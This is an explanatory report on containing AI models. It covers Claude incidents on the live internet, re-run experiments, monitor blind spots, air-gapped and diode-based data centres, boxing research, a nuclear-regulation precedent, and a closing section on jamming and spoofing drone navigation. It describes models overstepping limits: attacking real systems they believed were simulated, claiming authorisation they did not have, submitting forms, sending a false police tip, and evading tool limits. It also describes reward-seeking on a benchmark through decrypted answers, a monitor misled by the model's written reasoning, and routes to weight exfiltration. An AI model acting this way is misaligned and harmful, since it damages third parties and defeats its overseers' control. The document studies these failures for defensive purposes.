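Spoofing can therefore make a system worse at recognising when a situation is real. Many of Claude's training environments contain imitation websites and applications, and Anthropic suspects that this has biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in "a sandbox anyway".

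A model that mistakes a fake system for a real one may be too cautious and score badly on a test, whereas one that mistakes a real system for a fake may attack a stranger's system. An operator who uses simulations to contain a model would want it to lean towards the first mistake, but Anthropic's training may have taught it to lean towards the second.

### How the models read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of a 1,881-action run. At action 81 it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". A step later it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. One reason was that the systems gave the date as 2026. This is poor evidence, because people use models after their training data ends, so a model should expect the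 date to be later than its training data.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise evidence that the systems were real or was misreading it. They showed each tool result from the run, without the surrounding history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the matter in the remaining 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier reasoning and actions led it to interpret the results differently.

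Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share was around 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the package went online.

The research model investigated much more carefully, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on tests of whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model had judged 31% that way in the original run. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

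Opus 4.7 made a different error. When researchers questioned it during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real. But it also claimed authorisation 75% of the time, on the grounds that it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the environment had accidentally misled the model and that the model believed it. In July, Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The Next Web's conclusion does not fit Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real. Whether it fits Mythos 5 is unclear.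 Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, but the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was described as a private note, against 13% otherwise. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not write down.

### What happened when researchers edited the evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, researchers went back to the points where the attacks began or could have ended, changed the input, and ran the model again from there. The table shows how often each model carried on with the attack.

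| Model | Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the same route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| Research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by saying that the target is real | 0% |
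| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a business that is years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

Technical signs raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on at the same rate. The flat statement worked better, although in 22% of those re-runs the model started looking for a simulated place to publish the package. Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so more proof made no difference, but refusing it permission did.

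Anthropic acknowledges that these re-runs start in the middle of an attack, so a model may carry on partly because its history shows it attacking. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the replies from outside systems. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure.

The research model's original decision to stop now looks lucky, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs from the same point. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time, so it could do a lot of damage first. If its decisions depended on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

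A much simpler change worked better. Researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, every time. Losing a target is like losing a signal, and these models had no working safe fallback for it. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use one, but the command was broken.

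### The replication and its limits

A handful of transcripts are too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built new scenarios in which an AI system, the automated auditor, simulates the outside world, including a realistic but fake internet. In one scenario, a capture-the-flag exercise had no solution within its stated limits. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

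In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually dismissed the whole environment as fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

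But this time the models were right, because the replication was itself a simulation. The auditor's messages were machine-written, and Anthropic points out that they sometimes read that way. The figures exaggerate how dangerous the models would be on the real internet if such clues gave the scenario away, but they are a fair warning if the models convinced themselves it was a simulation because they could not finish the task honestly. The auditor was also actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that Mythos 5 is worse than its successors than of what any of the three would do online.

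The same problem would affect anyone who tests a contained model in a simulated world. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would outside one, as Mythos 5 apparently did, or better because it suspects it is being graded, and the operator sees only the resulting behavior.

Part of the difference between the models probably comes from training. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

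### A monitor that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic also ran its monitoring systems over the old transcripts to see which systems would have raised an alarm. Its newest monitors, which watch for attempts to escape a test environment and block the action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions.

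This second monitor is a language model that reads Claude's actions and the reasoning Claude writes down before it acts. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. The monitor treated the attack as permitted because attacking simulated systems would harm nobody. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

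Opus 4.7 had written openly about real users, and the monitor flagged about half of its actions without any such change. The monitor would have caught the research model too, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote it down. A monitor that never saw the reasoning would therefore miss some cases. An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, especially in hacking exercises, where the actions look hostile by design.

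### "You should not" and "you do not"

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to phrase limits as instructions. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

The second sentence is a claim about the network, and it is true only while the model is actually offline. If the model can still reach a website and trusts the claim, the obvious explanation for the website's reply is that someone has simulated it. The claim also doesn't prohibit anything, so a model that finds an open connection breaks no rule by using it. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open, so a model that gets a reply from a real website can tell that it has gone too far without having to decide whether the website is real.

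The edited re-runs give this advice indirect support, since a prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely and proof that the company was real did not. They also suggest that wording alone will not be enough. Researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A sentence at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 actions may have much less effect by the end, so an operator would do well to repeat it.

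The other rules for test partners cover what the sentence cannot ensure. Tests run without internet access by default, and the only outside connection is to the model itself. Partners verify this before every test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. Anthropic accepts that some tests need the internet, and for those it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

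### The cut-off of October 9

Anthropic then extended its transcript search beyond security tests and found more cases in which Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

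As with the Australian medical portal, a better sandbox would not have helped in most of these cases, because the model had permission to be online. On October 9, Anthropic announced that it was cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The restriction had previously covered only security tests and some others Anthropic considered high-risk.

Two of the cases show how hard it is to replace disconnection with instructions. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. In a different test, the same model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited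 logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cut-off will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It tested the measures against the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This is a weak test, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. It would be more convincing if the measures caught cases nobody had found yet, such as any in the transcripts Anthropic is still scanning.

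The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations, moved others offline and limited what Claude can do with its web tools. Developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet, so a company that runs them on stored pages can no longer compare its scores directly with its competitors'.

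The loss may be smaller than it looks, because access to the live web was already making some of these tests less reliable. BrowseComp, for example, measures how well a model finds hard-to-find information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak onto the public web in papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them during the test. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Testers can leave the leaked answers out of a stored collection of pages.

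Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but the October cut did not cause this move. The engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy across the company. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer, before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents. As a result of the wider effort, Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

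Staying online would also have had drawbacks, some of them legal. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once the victim of an AI agent's attack files a criminal complaint.

### Whether a model can stay offline

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected that models must eventually work online. Customers use Claude to search the web, fill in forms and operate websites, and Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access in its products. If Anthropic never tests a model on the live internet, customers will be the first to see how it behaves there.

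The replication strengthens the objection. Anthropic could not tell how far behaviour in a simulated internet predicts behaviour on the real one, and cutting off internet access leaves the company with little except simulations and old transcripts. Some of the October cases also arose from details that a designer of fake websites would probably not think of, such as a local government's property map that sends working access tokens to every visitor's browser.

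On the other hand, live testing can harm people outside the test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts the misconfigured tests with one by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet there as well. An accurate description of the network would not have prevented that. Customers' versions of Claude also have protections that the tested models lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters screen for hacking, which a made-up police tip does not involve.

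Von Arx's objection therefore counts more against a permanent cut than against Anthropic's, which has a condition for ending it. The condition covers only the monitors, so Anthropic could meet it with a model that still submits forms it shouldn't, as long as something stops the submission in time. The company is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, which addresses the behaviour itself, but it has not made success there a requirement for going back online.

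## Physically disconnected data centres

OpenAI keeps its training machines off the internet mainly with software, so the cables that could carry a model's traffic outside remain in place. A stricter operator would remove them. In August 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a design for a data centre with very little connection to the outside. In October several hundred scientists asked AI developers to start by disconnecting any model that can mount cyberattacks.

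### A blocked connection and an absent one

A firewall is a program that compares each packet (a small unit of network data) with a list of rules and discards those the rules forbid. An attacker can look for a mistake in the rules, a flaw in the program, or a permitted service that can itself connect to the outside. OpenAI's agents got out through permitted services both times, first the software package service and then the address lookup.

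Without a cable, an attacker has none of these to exploit. He needs a person to carry data across the gap, or a physical side effect, such as the faint radio signals that computers emit, with somebody outside to pick it up. A configuration mistake can't create a physical connection either. People do lay cables on purpose, though. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may create their own connections to get around technical problems, and an air gap causes many such problems.

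After the Hugging Face breach, several security specialists thought OpenAI should have used an air gap. Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and security, told Scientific American that the company "probably should have figured out a way" to do so, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of its setup. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such tests should be run "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Both were talking about a test of hacking ability, which is much easier to disconnect than a whole research programme.

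### How a data diode works

Few facilities can operate without exchanging data, so operators who remove the ordinary network often put data diodes in its place. OPSWAT, a company that sells them, says that diodes enforce one-way traffic in the hardware, often with optical fibre. In a simple design, a single fibre joins a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. Neither side has the other's component, so an intruder who took over the computers on both sides still couldn't send data backwards.

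Ordinary internet traffic cannot cross a one-way link, because the receiving computer normally has to confirm that each batch of data has arrived. The operator therefore runs a program at each end. The one on the sending side accepts the data and returns the confirmations itself, and the one on the receiving side reassembles what comes through. Since the receiver cannot request a missing piece, the sender has to include spare copies or extra data from which the receiver can rebuild it.

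A diode can block intrusions or leaks, depending on which way it lets data flow. Coleman, an executive at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, describes an attack on a town's water treatment plant that began with a phishing email, spread from the office network to the control system, and disrupted chemical dosing. He argues that a diode allowing data only out of the control system would have stopped it. The attackers were human, but the reasoning applies to any intruder. That diode would not stop secrets from leaving. At one gigabit per second, the top speed of a diode that Owl sells, a one-terabyte file would get out in a little over two hours.

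An AI service has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs traffic in both directions. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture*, a 2024 patent application, describes a trusted component that passes data from a less secure area to a more secure one through one diode, and back through a second. Two diodes pointing opposite ways make a two-way connection, so the protection comes mostly from whatever inspects the traffic between them. The diodes help by forcing all traffic through that inspection point and keeping questions and answers on separate paths.

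Partitioning applies the same principle inside the building. The operator divides the facility into areas, each with its own equipment, and lets data cross between them only at a few controlled points. An intruder who takes over the area that receives questions does not automatically gain control of the area that stores the model.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies these methods to inference, or running a trained model to answer queries. The aim is to protect models from the most advanced state-backed attackers, a standard RAND calls Security Level 5. These attackers might steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which are all anyone needs to run a copy), tamper with the model, or spy on its users.

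The facility has three main protections: strict partitions between its parts, one-way diodes that carry data between areas, and formally verified protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that govern what may cross. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets stated requirements, which is a stronger guarantee than testing it on examples. RAND also wants the builders to work from the facility's purpose down to its circuits and include only the features that the purpose requires.

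In normal operation, such a facility has to take in the weights and a stream of queries and let out only the answers. The weights, the algorithms that run them and the records of users' queries must stay inside.

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Security staff in these settings already accept similar restrictions.

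*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation from March 2026, shows more clearly how designers reach such a result. Comer, who is at RAND, and Young (2026) looked at how to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. They listed the losses that the operator could not accept, drew the steps of a generic data centre, and then removed every step and feature they could. The resulting design tolerated delays and ran intermittently. It had fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what people could physically bring in, and few staff on site. They came to see the data centre as a factory. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is roughly what OpenAI has done, has "limited upside".

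RAND says that operators could build its design now with proven technology, and recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step. The components have a track record in other industries, but the evidence for the complete design is still theoretical.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

RAND designed the facility to keep intruders out, but some of the same barriers would also obstruct a model trying to escape. The overlap is greatest for the most dangerous kind of escape, in which the model copies its weights to a machine elsewhere. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents in the Hugging Face breach acted on other companies' machines while their weights stayed on OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore still switch them off. Fortune (2026) reports that a model that copied its weights elsewhere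 would be a more serious loss of control, and that it might be impossible to find or shut down. A barrier that stops a spy from removing the weights should also stop the model from sending them out.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data would help against both. If the facility could send out only 10 kilobytes of answers per second in total, a terabyte of weights hidden in those answers would take more than three years to leave. But that rate is only about 2,500 tokens per second, enough for perhaps 500 people reading answers at the same time. A commercial service with millions of users would need a far higher limit, and the protection would shrink in proportion.

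Fixed software would also contain a model, though for a reason unrelated to theft. OpenAI's agents escaped by writing and running programs. Those techniques would not work in a facility that only turns queries into answers and runs nothing the model has written. However, the model could not act as an agent there, which many customers now pay for. An operator who adds a place for the model to run code has to contain that place as well, and RAND's proofs would cover it only if the operator extended them.

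Keeping records confidential could work against containment. To protect users from spies, the operator wants as few people as possible to see the queries and answers, but someone or something has to read them to notice a misbehaving model. The operator can put the monitor inside the barrier, but under a fixed-software rule could not easily improve it when a new kind of misbehaviour appeared. OpenAI changed its monitors repeatedly after July.

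None of the barriers restricts the content of a permitted answer. A model could give a user harmful instructions, or hide a flaw in a program that the user requested and will run on a connected computer. Either would reach the user even with the facility working as designed and the weights safe.

### The older argument about boxing

Researchers debated this problem, which they called boxing, long before any model could break into a server. A 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues describes a hypothetical system trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The system uses such bugs to raise its score, then breaks out of the simulated console for the same reason and runs code on a server, from which it might discover the internet. OpenAI's agents in 2026 were seeking the answers to a test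 rather than points, but they too used flaws in their surroundings to succeed.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement impractical in the long run. They agreed that confinement was not a long-term solution, but wanted to use it to test systems while researchers tried to give them safer properties, such as learning what people value or accepting correction. A system with those properties would not need to be confined, but they thought developers very unlikely to achieve them on the first try.

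They rejected an air gap on its own because, as they had argued in 2016, it protects neither the tests nor the hardware. For example, a system that rewrote the permanent low-level software of its machine could affect every later test on it, even with the gap intact. So they proposed combining several dissimilar barriers with alarms. They had good reason to want several, since every major sandbox and virtual machine product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. OpenAI's agents broke out of virtual machines nine years later, which supports their warning and is also a reason to include a physical gap among the barriers.

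The oldest objection is that a disconnected system still talks to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing a boxed AI, with volunteers as its gatekeepers. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2016 that he persuaded people to let him out even though they stood to gain money by refusing, and that others repeated the result. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on a professional with a job to lose. But he was an ordinary human using only text. Babcock and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations, and that at a still higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care.

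Clymer and colleagues reached a similar judgement in a 2024 framework for proving AI systems safe. They rated sixteen kinds of safety argument on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would extend to very powerful AI. Isolation rated well on the first two criteria but weakly on the third. Monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, and testbeds had the best overall ratings. One reason isolation scales weakly is that the argument depends on what the system cannot do. A model that cannot manipulate people or find unknown flaws is safe behind a barrier with a few small openings, but a more capable successor may not be. Isolation also scales weakly because the operator loses more by isolating a more capable model.

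### Disconnection as the default

The open letter of October 2026 calls for immediate disconnection. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories on the day of the appeal. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 from 34 countries, and the Greek outlet InfoCom later reported 499. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI.

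Their first recommendation is that organisations developing, deploying or testing models with hacking abilities should adopt strong containment at once and "initially default to air gapping". Their second is an international body that would set standards for containment methods that, unlike air gaps, allow a model some access to the outside. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. The signatories therefore see the air gap as a starting position that a developer could leave by meeting a standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a somewhat similar promise to reconnect when their own safeguards improve, but they set their own conditions for doing so.

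The request is ambiguous. dpa-AFX's explanation of it defines air gapping as isolating a network "physically or logically". Logical isolation means software rules, so under that definition a company could comply with a good firewall. NDTV reports that the signatories want a physical cut during testing. This is a much stronger demand, but it is narrower than the recommendation, which mentions deployment. Air-gapping a deployed model would cut off everyone who uses it over the internet.

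Steven Adler objected to physical disconnection because research teams would have to move to the data centres. He told Fortune that they would have to work "in Iowa or elsewhere" (translated from InfoCom's Greek report), and he doubted that the gain would be worth it for a company that did this alone. In the same article, the OpenAI security engineer says the burden is heavy because training draws on many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models learn.

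The signatories have an answer to Adler's doubt about acting alone. If every leading laboratory accepted the same rule, none would fall behind because of it, and one company's disconnected model would no longer have a connected equivalent at another. But the letter has no legal force, and a common rule would not make disconnection less inconvenient. Adler's doubt about the size of the gain is harder to settle. The signatories call some of the incidents an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, which suggests that ordinary care would have prevented those. However, OpenAI's red team found flaws in nearly every service that had stayed connected, even after the company had taken more than ordinary care, which is evidence for disconnection.

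The two positions are easier to reconcile for tests than for training. A hacking test has a clear beginning and end. Staff can load the model, the tasks and the target machines, run the test for a few days, and carry the results out on inspected media, so few of them need to live near the data centre. Training involves constant changes by people in many places, so Adler's argument is strongest there. For models with serious hacking ability, the case for air-gapped tests seems strong, and the case for air-gapped training depends on how much software barriers improve.

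Some AI companies have considered putting their cyber tests online instead. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that the industry was looking for ways to test what models can do in the real world without endangering real companies. Online testing would reverse a generation of practice in which software firms isolated their sandboxes. Realism is a fair reason to test online, given how badly Claude models judged whether their surroundings were simulated, but doing so puts third parties at risk.

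### What the operator gives up

Remote staff lose the most when a data centre is disconnected. An operator could reduce the loss by running a private cable from the data centre to a guarded office in a city, so that researchers would not have to move. Everything in that office, including laptops, printers and visitors, would then be inside the air gap. Laboratories would also have to change how they store model weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, and an air gap around a data centre does not protect those copies.

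Disconnecting a data centre slows software updates. Programmers normally download packages many times a day, but in a disconnected building someone has to inspect each one and carry it in. If the inspection takes two hours, a researcher who used to try twenty small changes in a day may manage four. The delays also weaken security, because known flaws stay open for longer. These flaws matter less while nobody outside can reach them, but a model running inside the data centre still can.

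Outside monitoring is hard to replace. In *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, Galpin-Swan (2026) lists what a disconnected organisation has to build for itself, including monitoring, reporting, identity checks and audit, which many companies otherwise get from a cloud provider. He warns that organisations that buy only the hardware and a model usually end up with a system that works but disappoints its users. Galpin-Swan's employer sells such installations, so he has an interest in describing them as difficult, though OpenAI gave similar reasons for keeping its connections for logging and authentication. A diode could send the logs out for analysis, but analysts who saw a problem would need a second route, perhaps a telephone call to a guard, to stop it.

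Customers can use an air-gapped model only where it is installed. Governments and armies may accept this because they already work in closed buildings, and a hospital might accept having its own machine on site. A company that sells a chatbot to the public cannot work this way. RAND therefore limits its recommendation to a few kinds of customer. A laboratory with an air-gapped development site must also eventually move a finished model to machines connected to the internet.

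### Nuclear plants as a precedent

American nuclear power plants have worked with similar rules for years. The binding regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, covers the protection of a plant's digital computers, communication systems and networks. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one approach that NRC staff consider acceptable. The staff write that plant owners remain responsible for providing "high assurance" that they have protected critical functions from cyberattack. In their letter, the scientists ask for containment to the same standard, in nearly the same words, but no regulator decides whether an AI company has met it.

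In practice, nuclear plants isolate their critical systems. NEI, the industry's policy organisation, calls isolation the first line of defence in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* and states that critical safety and security systems have no direct access to the web. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues, who work for security and consulting firms, describe how operators sort equipment into zones by how critical it is, put several protective layers in front of the most critical, and allow data to cross only at points such as firewalls, diodes and secure gateways. Operators also forbid "temporary" connections, which Babcock and colleagues expected impatient developers to create. RAND's partitions follow the same logic.

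Power plants can also be monitored from outside. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, separates the systems that run a plant from those used for maintenance, monitoring and diagnosis, and lets measurements pass from the first group to the second by one-way methods. At one plant, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Nuclear Power Facility Meets US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cybersecurity Regulations*, diodes removed all inbound access to the control network, while its stored readings continued to reach the office network.

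The nuclear precedent shows that a regulated industry can keep its most dangerous systems off the internet and stay in business. It transfers imperfectly to AI, because a reactor's safety system has one fixed job, has never needed the web to do it, and doesn't look for a way out. The outgoing data also differ. A plant sends out temperatures and pressures in formats that leave little room for anything else, whereas an AI laboratory's most useful logs are transcripts that the model wrote. A capable model could put into them a message for a human reader or an instruction for the AI monitor that checks them. An operator could send out hardware readings in similarly restrictive formats and keep the transcripts inside, where the staff who read them are already subject to the building's rules.

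The nuclear rules also led to a dispute about scope, and an AI rule would probably lead to a similar one. In 2014 NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow its regulation to the prevention of radiological sabotage, arguing that the broader text diverted resources from the equipment that mattered for safety. The signatories want their default to apply to "cyber-capable" models. Most good programming models can find some flaws in software, so a regulator would have to set a threshold for cyber capability and revise it as models improve.

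## Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation to stop drones

An outsider can cut off a drone in flight only by radio, and the satellite signals that give most drones their position also serve airliners, ships and telephone networks. The best evidence of what jamming and spoofing these signals achieves comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of the evidence of how it harms bystanders comes from the Baltic Sea. Most drones in these cases follow a preset route or have a human pilot, so they are evidence about AI only where engineers have added software that recognises terrain or targets.

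### How a receiver computes position and time

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a NIST-sponsored study by O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), reports that GPS has more than 30 satellites, each carrying four atomic clocks. Each satellite continually broadcasts its location and the time of sending. A receiver compares that time with its own clock when the message arrives, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

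With a perfect clock, the distances to three satellites would fix the receiver's position. But most receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. Because the same error affects every distance, the receiver can treat it as one more unknown and use a fourth satellite to solve for it. If **x** is the receiver's position, **sᵢ** the position of satellite *i*, and *δ* the clock error, each measured distance *dᵢ* satisfies:

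***dᵢ* = |x − sᵢ| + *δ* × (speed of light)**

Signals from four satellites let a receiver solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, altitude and *δ*, the error in its own clock. Basic GPS is accurate to about 8 metres 95% of the time. Solving for *δ* also gives the receiver the exact time, which is why telephone networks and power grids use GPS even though their equipment never moves.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up and transmit with a few dozen watts, spread over more than a third of the Earth's surface. A receiver picks up around a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, less than the background radio noise. It can detect the signal only because each satellite repeats a code that the receiver has stored. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away, a thousand times closer than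 a satellite, needs only about a millionth of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong.

Signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the Earth block them. From a height of *h* metres, the horizon is about 3.6 × √*h* kilometres away, or 36 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and 360 kilometres for an airliner at 10,000 metres. A ground jammer can therefore reach an airliner hundreds of kilometres away, but a low drone only within a few tens of kilometres.

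### Losing the signal and accepting a false one

A jammed receiver stops reporting a position, so the drone's software can detect the loss and switch to its fallback behaviour. The fallback never starts if the receiver is spoofed, because it keeps reporting positions. If the false signal places the drone 500 metres east of its route, the autopilot turns west and takes it off course. Spoofing can therefore push a drone away from its target, whereas jamming only makes its position less certain.

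Spoofing is also harder to do. The false position has to agree with the drone's other sensors, and software can easily reject one that jumps several kilometres in a second. The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) lists encrypting the signal and authenticating its message as further defences. (GNSS is the general name for satellite navigation systems.) Neither fully stops a replay attack, in which somebody rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals after a short delay, because their content is authentic.

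Besides satellite navigation, an attacker can also jam or spoof the radio links that pilots use to control small drones. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, found that Russian forces were far more effective at jamming these links with broadband noise than at systematically spoofing them.

### What a drone can use instead

Nearly every drone carries accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure changes in its speed and direction. Starting from the last known position, the software adds up these changes to estimate where the drone has gone. Nobody can jam this method, but its errors grow over time.

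If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the estimated speed is wrong by *bt* after *t* seconds, and adding up the wrong speeds gives a position error of ½*bt*². The table shows the position error for a sensor with an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, and for one with a tenth of that error.

| Time since the signal disappeared | Position error, *b* = 0.01 m/s² | Position error, *b* = 0.001 m/s² |
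|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.5 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 45 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 180 m |

A drone that flies ten times as long without a satellite signal builds up a hundred times the position error, so jamming stops long flights more readily than short ones. Real drift is usually worse, because gyroscope errors tilt the software's estimate of which way is down, and the software then counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

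The formula also gives the area a defender has to jam. If drones with the cheaper sensor fly at 50 metres a second, their error takes 100 seconds to reach 50 metres, so a defender who wants them to miss by that much has to jam the last 5 kilometres of their path. If they might come from any direction, he has to jam a circle of about 79 square kilometres. With the better sensor, the distance grows to nearly 16 kilometres and the circle to about 790 square kilometres. A sensor ten times better therefore means jamming ten times the area, which affects ten times as many bystanders if they are evenly spread.

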